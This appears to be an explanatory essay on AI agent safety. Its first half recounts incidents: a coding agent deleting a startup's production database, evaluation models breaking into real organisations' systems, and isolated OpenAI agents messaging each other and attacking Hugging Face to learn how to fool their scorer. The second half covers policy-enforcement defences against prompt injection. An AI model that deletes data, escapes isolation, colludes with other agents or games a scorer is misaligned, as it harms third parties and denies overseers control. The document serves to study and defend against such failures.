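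### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

A team can estimate the chance of a type of failure it has not yet seen, using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If each run shows at most one type of failure, the chance that the next run shows a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. For example, if 12 types of failure each appear exactly once in 1,000 runs, the estimate is 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

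This works because a randomly chosen run would have surprised someone who had seen only the other 999 exactly when its type of failure occurs in none of them, which is true of 12 of the 1,000 runs. The team should therefore expect a new type of failure about once in the next 83 tasks. The estimate is rough, since another thousand runs could easily have produced 8 or 16 such types, but it is more informative than the length of the list of known failures, which doesn't show how much is missing.

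The estimate doesn't measure severity. The 1.2% might all be misspelled file names, or it might include deleting the only copy of a database.

The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides failures into types. Suppose that in the 12 runs the agent deleted 12 different things the user wanted to keep, such as a photograph, a spreadsheet and a draft. If the team records these as 12 types, the estimate is 1.2%. If it records them all as "deleted something the user wanted", it has seen one type 12 times, and the estimate is zero. Both estimates are right, because the next deletion will probably involve something new but will still belong to the broader type.

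### When the tasks or the model change

Both calculations assume that future runs will resemble the test runs. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, on an incident in which its agents broke into another company's systems, shows how much agents' behaviour can depend on their tasks. The agents were being tested on 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. A tester whose sample contained few unsolved tasks would have seen little of this behaviour, and the resulting bound would not have applied to a deployment with many.

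The failure rate also depends on the model and on how long it works. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the exchange when they had more room to reason, and that unauthorised probing of their surroundings became more common during one training run. A later version of the same model could therefore fail more often than the one that passed the test. Strictly speaking, the tester has to repeat all the testing for each new model.

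Runs may not even be independent. If agents can message each other, one agent's discovery becomes available to hundreds of others, and 300,000 runs may provide no more evidence than a much smaller number of independent ones. A long record without failures would then show mainly that no agent had yet made the discovery.

### Foreseeing a kind and foreseeing an instance

The example of the 12 deletions suggests that a person can foresee a kind of failure, such as an agent deleting something valuable, without foreseeing a particular instance, such as an agent deleting a certain folder because it misread a path. This matters for writing rules because a rule can be based on the kind of failure alone. The woman who makes her Photos folder read-only needs to foresee only that an agent might delete something valuable.

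It's fairer to count a kind of accident as foreseen only if someone had described it beforehand in enough detail to write a rule that would have stopped the one that happened. Otherwise it's easy to overrate foresight after an accident, because a description as vague as "the agent did something harmful" covers every accident.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on commercial agents, most of which begin with a prompt injection. In one, a poisoned document made ChatGPT's Mac app send all of the user's later conversations to the attacker. In another, the attacker took over a victim's DeepSeek account. The paper matches each attack to the long-established security principles that the product violated. In all eleven, the product let information reach a place it shouldn't, a problem for which Dorothy Denning published a formal model in 1976. In at least six, the product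 also violated least privilege.

This is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, since almost any theft of data violates the principle that secrets shouldn't reach outsiders. The collection was also unlikely to include an unknown kind of failure, because ten of the eleven cases come from the blog of one security researcher, J. Rehberger, who looks for this sort of weakness.

But one of the attacks passes the stricter test. The developers of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had foreseen this kind of attack and made the agent ask for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers. They had mistakenly exempted an ordinary network command, which an attacker could use to get passwords and keys off a user's machine. Limiting which outside servers the machine could contact would not have required a complete list of commands.

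### A deleted production database

In April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion took one call to the company's cloud provider and caused a 30-hour outage. Most of what is known comes from the founder, Jer Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* dates his post about the incident to 25 April.

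People had described this kind of failure well before then. Google's Antigravity agent had already deleted the contents of a developer's drive. Doshi and colleagues, whose paper was on the programme of a conference that ended on 18 April, list overwriting critical records and accidentally deleting files among the risks of agents. Long before agents existed, administrators knew that backups should be out of reach of anything that can delete the original.

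The specific failure was harder to predict. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent had production-level access to the provider's systems. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it said it had assumed the wrong scope for its action and had not checked. A model's explanation of its past behaviour is a reconstruction and may be wrong, but that hardly matters for writing a rule, because an agent without permission to delete production data can't delete it for any reason.

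An analyst who checked PocketOS part by part might have found nothing broken. The provider's deletion command deleted what the agent told it to, and it apparently normally removed the backups along with the database. STPA requires an analyst to start from the loss, in this case of customer data, and so to ask which single actions could destroy both the database and its backups. That question would probably have exposed the problem, but a small startup might not have had time to ask it.

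### Real companies mistaken for a simulation

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during what they had been told was a test. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of text by attacking fictional companies. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the environment.

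In one scenario the fictional company shared its name with a real website, and the model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. In every case the models used basic techniques.

Accidentally connecting a test environment to the internet is a very old kind of failure. Anthropic had stated the right limit, but nobody had verified that it was in force. It would have been hard to predict that an invented company would share its name with a real site, or that a model would take the current date as proof that its surroundings were staged. Nobody needed to predict either, because testing every route to the internet works for any scenario. Anthropic writes that doing so before the start would have helped surface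 the problem sooner.

The disclosure also gives a failure rate, which is rarely measured. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found that six, or about 1 in 23,500, had led to a break-in. If the runs were independent, a team that checked 1,000 of them perfectly would have had a 4% chance of finding a break-in, and would have needed to check about 70,000 for a 95% chance. But four of the six came from one scenario, so the runs weren't independent, which makes a small sample even less reliable.

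The earliest of these runs took place in April, and nobody noticed until Anthropic went through its records in July. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed either. For three months, anyone at Anthropic could have counted these runs as clean. Although they were only tests, they also did real damage, which is a problem for a method that requires hundreds of thousands of such tests.

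The models reacted differently when signs appeared that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it, but reasoned its way back to believing the targets were simulated. An internal research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison. Still, test results for any one of these models are not a safe guide to the other two.

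### The Hugging Face intrusion

The most serious incident of that month occurred while OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and confined the agents to isolated environments. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. They ran code in 41 worker processes on its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

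OpenAI let investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, read over a thousand records of the agents' reasoning and actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other used a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

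Anyone setting up the July test could have expected part of this, namely that some agents would cheat. The agents were trying to get a passing score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI describes it as a long-standing problem that its own researchers were writing about a decade ago. A summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), published in May, reports that agents cheated in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take over eight hours.

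Few people expected the agents that attacked Hugging Face to organise. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a collective of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, lists what she had got wrong even after reading OpenAI's first announcement. She had imagined a few agents escaping separately. She had thought reports of agents leaving notes for each other were garbled, and hadn't expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group. She had also assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers, but METR concluded that they already had a way to produce them and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

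OpenAI's report, by contrast, describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The two investigations differed about the attack's purpose even after weeks of reading the agents' own reasoning, so probably no one could have been expected to predict it beforehand. But a rule against isolated agents contacting each other or the internet applies regardless of their purpose. OpenAI had intended both limits, and the agents got past them through a shared internal service. Whether anyone can build limits that hold against such agents is a question about containment.

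OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, models that keep trying for a long time, and messages from other agents. Each of these was known separately. The test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, OpenAI values persistence in its models, and the messages had begun in May. But nobody seems to have worked out how the three would interact, which is the sort of question STPA is used to answer. An analyst could have found the interaction, but only by treating a software download service as a channel between agents, which is obvious mainly in hindsight.

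By July, however, OpenAI had seen such failures in its own tests. In late May, one of its internal teams had observed an agent using a message board, and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to another test run in which agents were doing much the same, and the staff on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the shared service. They closed the routes the agents had used, but the same kinds of failure recurred after the tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to leave each other messages, and by 9 July one had reached the internet through a different weakness.

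Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker response, and says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand how significant the messages were at the time. It also says that its current monitoring, in which a model reads the agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its detection of this behaviour after seeing what had happened, so it is much less certain how well the monitor would detect the next kind of failure.

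## Fixed rules for agents with a narrow job

The rule that an airline's booking agent may not cancel a partly flown trip comes from τ²-Bench, a widely used test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a phone company. The agent's instructions include the rule, but the cancellation tool doesn't enforce it. Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University observed that an agent can therefore cancel a flight the passenger has already taken.

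### From a sentence to a check

To enforce the rule, a programmer can put a check between the agent's request and the cancellation tool:

```
before cancel_reservation(booking_id):
    booking = look up booking_id in the airline's database
    if any flight in booking has departed:
        refuse, and reply "The passenger has flown part of this trip"
    otherwise:
        run the cancellation
```

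The result doesn't depend on how the customer phrased the request or why the agent made the call. But the programmer had to interpret the sentence, and in this version "flown" means "departed". A passenger who missed the first flight therefore can't cancel the rest of the trip through the agent, which the airline may not have intended.

The check also needs a reliable source of facts. If it relied on the agent's claim that the passenger hadn't travelled yet, an agent that was mistaken or had read a malicious message could get past it. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks like this one. The system accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages.

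The wording of a rule determines what happens when a fact is missing. If nobody has checked whether the flights have left, a rule that refuses a cancellation if the passenger has flown would let the cancellation through, while a rule that permits one only if the passenger has not flown would block it. *Soteria* (2026), which states the airline's rules in formal logic, uses the second form. It requires every cancellation to come after a look-up of the same booking and a check of the same flights that found none flown.

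### Four kinds of check

The simplest kind, argument validation, compares the values in a call with a limit or a record. The flown-flight rule is an example. Another is the airline's rule that customers may add checked bags but not remove them, which code can enforce by comparing the new number of bags with the old one.

Access control limits whose records an agent can reach and which tools it can use. In Hong and colleagues' version of the airline agent, the cancellation tool also requires a customer ID and cancels a ticket only if the ID matches the ticket's owner. The agent fills in that ID itself, so a stricter design would take the ID from the customer's login.

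Some rules concern the order of calls, such as a rule that blocks all other tools until the customer has logged in. To enforce such a rule, a check has to keep a record of earlier calls. The check can refuse a call, but it can't force one, as *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) points out. This is a problem for Doshi and colleagues' rule that the calendar agent must email every guest after changing an event. If the agent changes the event and then stops, there is no call to refuse. The developer would have to make the program send the emails.

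The most demanding kind of rule tracks where data may flow. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that is summarising a vendor's document when it comes across a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address. Their rule blocks any action that sends something outside the company and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. The "untrusted" and "sensitive" labels carry over from one step to the next, so an email based on a summary of a sensitive file also counts as sensitive. The agent can still email a summary of a public document. But somebody has to label the sources first, and if the tracking is too cautious, everything may soon be treated as sensitive, as with the calendar agent.

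Hong and colleagues also count three simpler devices as guardrails. A program can reject calls in the wrong format, ask the customer for confirmation instead of relying on the agent to do so, or send a fixed message in place of one the agent wrote.

### What share of the rules code can enforce

Few tests of agent safety state rules that code could check. Of the 80 benchmarks Hong and colleagues reviewed, 68 (85%) did not. Of those, 49 stated no requirements at all, and 19 gave only goals such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill" without explaining what counts as unsafe. Unstated requirements can also conflict. In one task from a benchmark for sales software, the agent should refuse to say whether a potential customer is qualified, because that would violate privacy, but in another task it should answer a nearly identical question.

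Hong and colleagues then examined the requirements for three narrow agents: the airline agent in τ²-Bench, an in-car voice assistant in CAR-bench, and a medical records assistant in MedAgentBench. They set aside sentences that only gave information or that the agent's behaviour could not satisfy. They judged that code could enforce 93 of the remaining 126 requirements (74%). Simple checks were enough for 88 of those 93 (95%). The other five, all medical, needed code that enforced an order of calls or tracked data.

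They also ran the agents with the rules only in the prompt, and again with coded checks added.

| Test set and model | Requirements code can enforce | Tasks with a violation, rules in prompt only | Tasks completed, rules in prompt only | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench airline, GPT-4o | 42 of 51 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench airline, GPT-5 | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
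| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The table counts only violations of rules that the researchers had coded, so the rate was necessarily zero with the checks on. Without them, the medical agent's violation rate was 39% when it had general tools for web requests and 23% when it had eight specific ones. When simulated users tried to manipulate it, even the agent with specific tools broke a rule in 62% of tasks.

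The checks didn't reduce task completion in any of these tests. The gains for the car and medical agents are statistically significant, but the airline gains could be due to chance because that test has only 50 tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that the refusals helped because the agent learned from each one which rule it had broken and could then try something else. The scoring also matters because, as Yu and colleagues note, a forbidden cancellation leaves the airline's database in the wrong state, so τ²-Bench already counts the task as failed.

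Fixed checks help less when an agent rarely breaks the rules, mainly by guarding against the occasional violation. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, checks based on the same airline policy raised one model's success rate from 39% to 54% but made no difference to a smaller model that seldom violated the policy.

The remaining 26% of requirements fell into four groups. The first concerns style, such as a rule that the medical assistant must stay neutral. The second forbids the agent to make up information. The third requires it to follow a procedure, such as asking for a customer's details before the details of the trip. The fourth relies on common sense, for example about what counts as an explicit request for compensation. A second model can judge some of these requirements, though it makes mistakes. A developer could also enforce a procedure by giving each stage to a separate agent. Some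 of these rules are important. Hong and colleagues cite a case in which Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled.

The 74% also depends on the choice of policies. For the two policies that came with their benchmarks, the share was 59 of 69, or 86%. For the medical policy it was 60%, but that policy was artificial. A language model drafted part of it, and the rest came from a small sample of the 5,138 candidate requirements that an automated hazard analysis (STPA) had produced. *PROBE* (2026) reports a share of 16 of 20, or 80%, for another flight-booking agent, although its developers wrote those policies with checking in mind.

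### The cost of discovery

All these figures start from an existing list of requirements. They show that known rules are often easy to enforce in code, but not how much work it takes to find them. For the medical agent, Hong and colleagues classed 34 requirements as enforceable, but left ten of those uncoded because the researchers lacked the medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug. A medical expert would have to list those units before code could check them.

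Even the airline policy is incomplete. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined it clause by clause for the travel technology company Amadeus and found 15 gaps, which affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. For example, the policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket, but it allows upgrading the cabin, and it allows changing the flights on a better ticket. It doesn't specify whether an agent may upgrade a basic economy ticket and then change the flights. A check on each call separately would permit the whole sequence. When the benchmark's maintainers later revised the affected tasks, they allowed this workaround in one task and refused it in another. The airline has to decide whether to allow it, because a programmer can't determine that from the policy, however carefully they read it.

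Cao also found two gaps in the shop's policy, but neither affected any task. The shop's tools contained 32 coded checks, compared with 18 in the airline's, and any change to an order moved it into a status that blocked further changes. The agent therefore never reached the cases the policy had left open. This suggests that a blunt check can sometimes cover situations its author didn't foresee. But the shop's policy was also much simpler, and Cao says two examples aren't enough to separate the effects.

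The objection about discovery is a good reason to doubt that securing a new narrow agent is cheap. It applies less to a company that already has written rules for its staff, because the company has already done much of the discovery. But those rules were probably written for people who can ask a supervisor about an unusual case, so someone still has to check them for gaps.

### The labour of writing rules and labels

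There is little published evidence on how many hours or how much money it takes to write and maintain agent rules. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) reports that security engineers saved time by deploying two model-written policies after minimal changes. Most other evidence is about how accurately models write and maintain rules.

A model can draft rules quickly, but many of the drafts are wrong. Yu and colleagues had a model extract candidate rules from the τ²-Bench policies. Their system found that 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop rules could not work as written. One rule required customers to prove their identity before the agent could use any tool, including the two look-up tools it needed to identify them. A program can catch this kind of error by comparing the rule with the list of tools.

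Other errors show up only when a developer tests the rule on past conversations. Under the phone company's policy, the agent must check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue, which would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

After corrections and the removal of duplicates, ten airline rules and five shop rules remained. With these in force, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. About half of the shop's remaining violations involved two clauses that the system had never turned into rules. Automation removed only part of the labour, because people still had to prepare the vocabulary the rules were built from, which had 34 conditions across the three businesses, each with code to test it.

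Having more rules can also make an agent less useful. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) automatically translated more of the medical policy into code than Hong and colleagues had by hand. Of 300 recorded runs that had already passed the hand-coded checks, the longer policy would have blocked 167, including 85 of the 86 that tried to change a record. A medical assistant that can hardly ever update a record isn't much use. Mondl and colleagues present the result as better coverage, but they didn't measure whether the agent could still do its job.

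Data tracking also requires labelling, which Doshi and colleagues describe as laborious to do by hand. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) compared a model's labels for 80 tools with human ones. The two sets agreed closely, but the model rated a web-browsing tool as less sensitive than people did, although attackers could use it for phishing. Wrong labels could cause leaks or needless refusals, so a person probably has to review the model's labels.

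There is even less evidence about maintenance. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) argues that hand-maintained tools would take up engineering time whenever their environment changes, but it doesn't measure this. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) adds that a new rule can seem reasonable by itself but interfere with most of the useful ways to do a task when combined with the existing rules. Anyone who adds a rule should therefore retest the whole set.

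These costs are probably higher for open-ended agents. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 software projects' instructions for coding agents and found that only 26.4% of the machine-checkable rules included all the information needed to check them.

### Is a fully specified agent just a script?

Some people would say these rules defeat the purpose of an agent. If a company specifies every step, the model has nothing left to decide, and an ordinary program could do the same work faster and more cheaply.

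Fixed rules are the right choice for some jobs. Suppose a customer enters a booking number on a web page and clicks "cancel". The program checks that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip, then checks that at least one of these conditions holds: the customer booked within the past 24 hours, the airline cancelled a flight, the ticket is in business class, or the customer has insurance. A language model would add only expense and a chance of error. Companies have long used workflow software for procedures like this, where the steps are set in advance.

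But most of the airline's rules forbid certain actions rather than prescribe the next one. Eight of the agent's 14 tools only look things up or do calculations, so the rules mainly need to cover the six that change something. Suppose a customer wants to reach Boston before a wedding on Saturday, has two bags, and would accept a nearby airport if it saves money. The agent can search for routes, ask how early is too early, and compare the cost of a new ticket with that of changing the old one. The flown-flight rule doesn't restrict any of this. The rule takes only a few lines to write, while a script for every such conversation would be enormous.

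Doshi and colleagues make a similar point about calendars. People can resolve a clash by delaying, moving or cancelling a meeting, and the best choice may depend on what the other attendees say when the agent emails them. A hard-coded method would handle this badly, but a few firm rules about privacy and notice still make sense.

Yu and colleagues' airline test suggests that checks can greatly restrict an agent's actions without making it less useful. With the checks on, the agent made 116 state-changing calls instead of 353 and completed 47.6% of tasks instead of 39.2%, though the difference in completion could be due to chance. The checks blocked 226 attempts, 61% of them because the agent hadn't obtained the customer's confirmation. In those cases, the agent could ask the customer and try again.

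A company can also combine the two approaches by having the agent work out what the customer wants and then call a script that handles the whole cancellation. The model is worth paying for where requests vary a lot, but a script is better where the steps are always the same.

Fixed rules block more legitimate work as an agent's job gets broader. Yu and colleagues also tested them on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where the agent often has to act on names or addresses it finds in messages. One rule was meant to refuse changes involving anyone or anything the user hadn't named, but it didn't cover some of the tools. After the researchers fixed this, successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 to none, but the agent's success on harmless tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3% because many of the names it needed were only in the messages.

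## Rules generated for each task

Yu and colleagues' Slack rule blocked so much harmless work because the same rule applied to every request. A task-specific policy can let the agent invite the colleague named in Bob's message while it handles that request, then forbid all invitations during the next one. Paying a security engineer to write a policy for every request, even one to summarise an inbox, would be too expensive, so several research groups have a language model write the policy and ordinary code enforce it.

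### A policy written from trusted text

The basic design, Conseca, comes from *Contextual Agent Security*, a paper by two Google researchers (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025). Before the agent starts, a separate model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions, and any other information the developer chooses to trust, such as the date or folder names. This model writes a policy that lists the tools the agent may use, conditions on their arguments, and a plain-English reason for each condition. Code then checks every tool call against the policy. If a call breaks the policy, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

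The policy-writing model never reads emails, web pages or the contents of files. An attacker's email may still mislead the agent, but by then the policy is fixed.

In one example, Alice asks the agent to reply to any urgent work emails. The resulting policy forbids `delete_email`. It allows `send_email` only if the sender is Alice, the recipient has a work address and the subject contains "urgent". The agent writes the subject line, so it can meet the last condition by putting "urgent" in the subject of any email.

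Developers have to decide how much information to trust as a basis for the rules. If the model has a list of colleagues' addresses, it can limit the agent to one team instead of the whole company. But each added source is another that an attacker might be able to alter. For the woman with the full disk, folder names would be worth including, since the model could then exclude a folder called Photos from deletion.

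Tsai and Bagdasarian tried a prototype on 20 office tasks. On average, the agent completed 14.0 of them without a policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. The researchers also planted an email that asked the agent to forward messages. Conseca let the agent do so only when the user had told it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, while the policy against deletion never prevented it. The pilot was small and used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now an old model, so it shows little more than that the idea can work.

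Conseca has trouble with requests such as "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", because a model must write the policy before anyone opens the email, and that model is not allowed to read it.

### Updating the policy during the task

One solution is to let the policy change. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model proposes a new policy as tool results arrive. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, then compares the new policy with the old one. If the new policy permits nothing the old one refused, it takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval, which the developer can assign to a person or settle in advance by always refusing or always accepting.

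On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval. Shi and colleagues report that the attack success rate there fell from 39.9% to 1.0%.

Xiang and colleagues object that the model proposing Progent's updates reads raw tool results, so an attacker can try to mislead it as well as the agent. The solver stops a misled model from widening the policy unnoticed, but it can't determine whether the wider policy is justified. The protection therefore depends on the judgment of whoever approves the change.

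### Sapien's refund policy

Sapien, which Google researchers described in October 2026, needs fewer updates because its policies can refer to results that the agent hasn't seen yet. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", a policy in plain notation might be:

```
1. list_transactions, and save the result as T
2. then, once, send_money(recipient, amount), provided that
       T contains a payment received in the past week
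       from this recipient and for this amount
Refuse every other call.
```

The agent can't send money before it has looked at the transactions, because the policy fixes the order. It can't pay a stranger or make up an amount, because code checks the recipient and the amount against T. A tool allowlist for the same request would contain `list_transactions` and `send_money` and let the agent send any amount to anyone.

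Even this policy doesn't fully determine the right action. If two people sent money last week, the policy allows the agent to refund either of them. But at worst, the agent will return a payment to someone who really made it.

Tiffany and colleagues build such policies from a few operations. A policy can put calls in order, offer a choice between them, allow repetition, or let the steps of two jobs mix freely. Mixing makes enforcement harder. Suppose the user wants the agent to forward an invoice from a firm called Acme and answer Bob's question. The agent searches the inbox twice, and at first either search could belong to either job, so Sapien keeps both possibilities open. When the agent forwards a message, Sapien checks which search returned an Acme invoice and drops the other possibility.

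A policy can also contain a gap to fill in later. If the user asks an agent to work through an online to-do list, the first policy allows only one call, which fetches the page. A model then reads the page and writes the rest of the policy. This lets outside text into the policy, but the user chose that text as their instructions. Anyone who can edit the list could add a harmful task to it without tricking a model.

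The policy can use a model to answer yes-or-no questions about conditions that code can't test, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a file. The model receives only the two texts it has to compare. If someone tricks it into wrongly answering yes, the conditions on the recipient and the number of emails still apply.

Sapien has a model draft the policy with its reasons, then check the draft against a list of common faults, such as leaving out a tool the agent needs for reading. Sapien shows the agent the finished policy. When the agent proposes a forbidden call, Sapien also shows it which argument failed and the code of the test.

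### How many tasks the agent still completes

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on AgentDojo and Toolathlon with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. In each run, the same model wrote the policy and acted as the agent. AgentDojo's 97 short tasks are set in an office workspace, Slack, a travel service and a bank, each with 11 to 28 tools. Toolathlon's 108 tasks take dozens of turns. To save money, the researchers ran all 108 only with Gemini 3.8 Flash and used a random 20 for the other models.

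On AgentDojo, the agent completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien than without it, depending on the model, and up to two fewer with an allowlist written by the same model. On the full Toolathlon set, Sapien's success rate was within 4% of the unconstrained agent's. On the 20-task sample, the agent succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without.

On Toolathlon the agent did worse under the allowlist, even though it has fewer conditions, because an allowlist must either grant a tool completely or withhold it. In one AgentDojo task with an emailed to-do list, the model that wrote the allowlist withheld `send_email` because the tool could leak data, so the agent couldn't send a reply that the list called for. Sapien left a gap in the policy until the agent had read the list, and the policy then allowed an email only to the list's sender.

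When Sapien made a task fail, the usual cause was a wrong guess about data the policy writer hadn't seen, as with the London hotel. Other failures came from a missing tool for reading or an unforeseen workaround. These were failures of foresight, even though the policy writer knew the request and had only one task to foresee.

A wrongful block matters less when the agent has another way to do the task. On Toolathlon, Sapien blocked about two calls per task, and the agent got past 84% of these blocks within one retry. Blocks were much rarer on AgentDojo, with 54 in 388 runs, but the agent made an allowed call after only 17 of them. Of the 20 tasks in which a block occurred, 11 failed. Most of these blocks stopped the only call that could do what the user wanted, such as changing a scheduled payment.

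### What a hijacked agent could still do

Most security tests plant an attack and count how often the agent falls for it, so the result depends partly on how well the model resists. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, and asked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They also assumed that the attacker could fool every yes-or-no check. An agent without a policy therefore scores zero.

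| Test | Attack goals ruled out by allowlist | Attack goals ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The 5% to 7% that remains on AgentDojo can't be compared with Progent's 1.0%, because Progent's figure comes from attacks on a working agent that often resisted them.

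The allowlist does well on AgentDojo because many attack goals there need a tool that the user's task doesn't. The attack goals written for Toolathlon use the task's own tools and data. In one task, the agent compiles interview feedback into a file, and the attacker wants a rejected candidate to appear as a strong hire. The agent must be able to write that file. Code can check the file's name and location, but not whether the recommendation matches what the interviewers wrote.

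Attacks like these, which depend on meaning, made up 82% of those that Sapien left open on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon. A real yes-or-no check would presumably catch some of them, so protection may be better than the table suggests, but the tests don't show by how much. The check couldn't catch others at all. One AgentDojo goal, which accounts for 36% of the successful attacks on that benchmark, is just to make the agent say a particular sentence to the user, which involves no tool call.

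The rest came from loose policies. On Toolathlon, 16% of the open attacks were possible because the policy was broader than necessary, for instance naming a folder instead of a file. On AgentDojo, 16% relied on reading tools, which Sapien often leaves unrestricted so that the agent can explore. Restricting these tools would stop the attacks, but it would also block tasks that need a page nobody anticipated.

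### A model that limits a model

Tiffany and colleagues argue that letting a language model write the guardrail isn't circular, even though people want guardrails because they don't trust a language model to choose its own actions. Nothing an attacker writes reaches the model that writes the policy, unless the user has delegated the task to an outside source. Turning one request into a policy is also a short, well-defined job, whereas an agent that works for dozens of steps has many chances to drift or improvise. They compare this arrangement to a conventional program that reads its instructions, gives up the privileges it won't need, and only then opens data from the network.

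This approach works well against attackers but less well against honest mistakes. If a request is ambiguous, the model may misread it in the same way when it writes the policy and when it acts. Tiffany and colleagues concede that a vague request produces a broad policy. When a user says "reply to Bob" and the inbox contains two Bobs, Sapien permits a reply to either. Sapien would probably do little for the woman who types "free up some disk space", because its policy writer receives only those words and the tool descriptions, with no information about her Photos folder.

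Xiang and colleagues think that agents can't avoid using models for some security decisions, and that this is acceptable if the system tightly restricts both what the model reads and what it may decide. Sapien's yes-or-no questions meet both conditions. Writing the policy meets only the first, since the model reads very little but decides nearly everything.

Comparing a model's policies with better ones shows how much this matters. Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Only What You've Signed Up For*, using a system called CoDA. It works on diffusion language models, which produce a whole passage at once and refine it repeatedly, and it applies the policy at every refinement. For each AgentDojo task, the researchers prepared an "oracle" policy, a model's draft revised over several rounds with human checking. They compared these with policies that GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini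 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each wrote in one attempt. The attacker could adapt and had up to 100 tries per case.

| AgentDojo setting | Policy | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | None | 54% | 78% |
| Bank | Oracle | 44% | 0% |
| Bank | Written by a model | 51–55% | 9–12.5% |
| Slack | None | 63% | 95% |
| Slack | Oracle | 67% | 0% |
| Slack | Written by a model | 48–52% | 0% |

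These figures are for DiffusionGemma, the stronger of the two agents tested. In the bank, the models' policies were too loose and let about one attack in ten through. On Slack, they stopped every attack but were apparently too strict, since the agent finished fewer tasks than it did under the oracle policies. With fixed attacks, the agent also finished fewer Slack tasks under the models' policies (about 43%) than under the oracle policies (57%).

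A company couldn't have an oracle policy for each new request. Cardei and colleagues treat it as an upper bound, partly because they refined some of the policies after seeing how the agent performed.

For a request to refund a given bank account for what its owner had sent, Claude Opus 5 wrote a policy that allowed only the tools for listing transactions and sending money, and fixed the recipient to the account number in the request. CoDA's simpler policy language doesn't allow a much tighter policy, because its rules can't refer to an amount that the agent finds later. A hijacked agent could therefore refund too much, which Sapien's policy would prevent.

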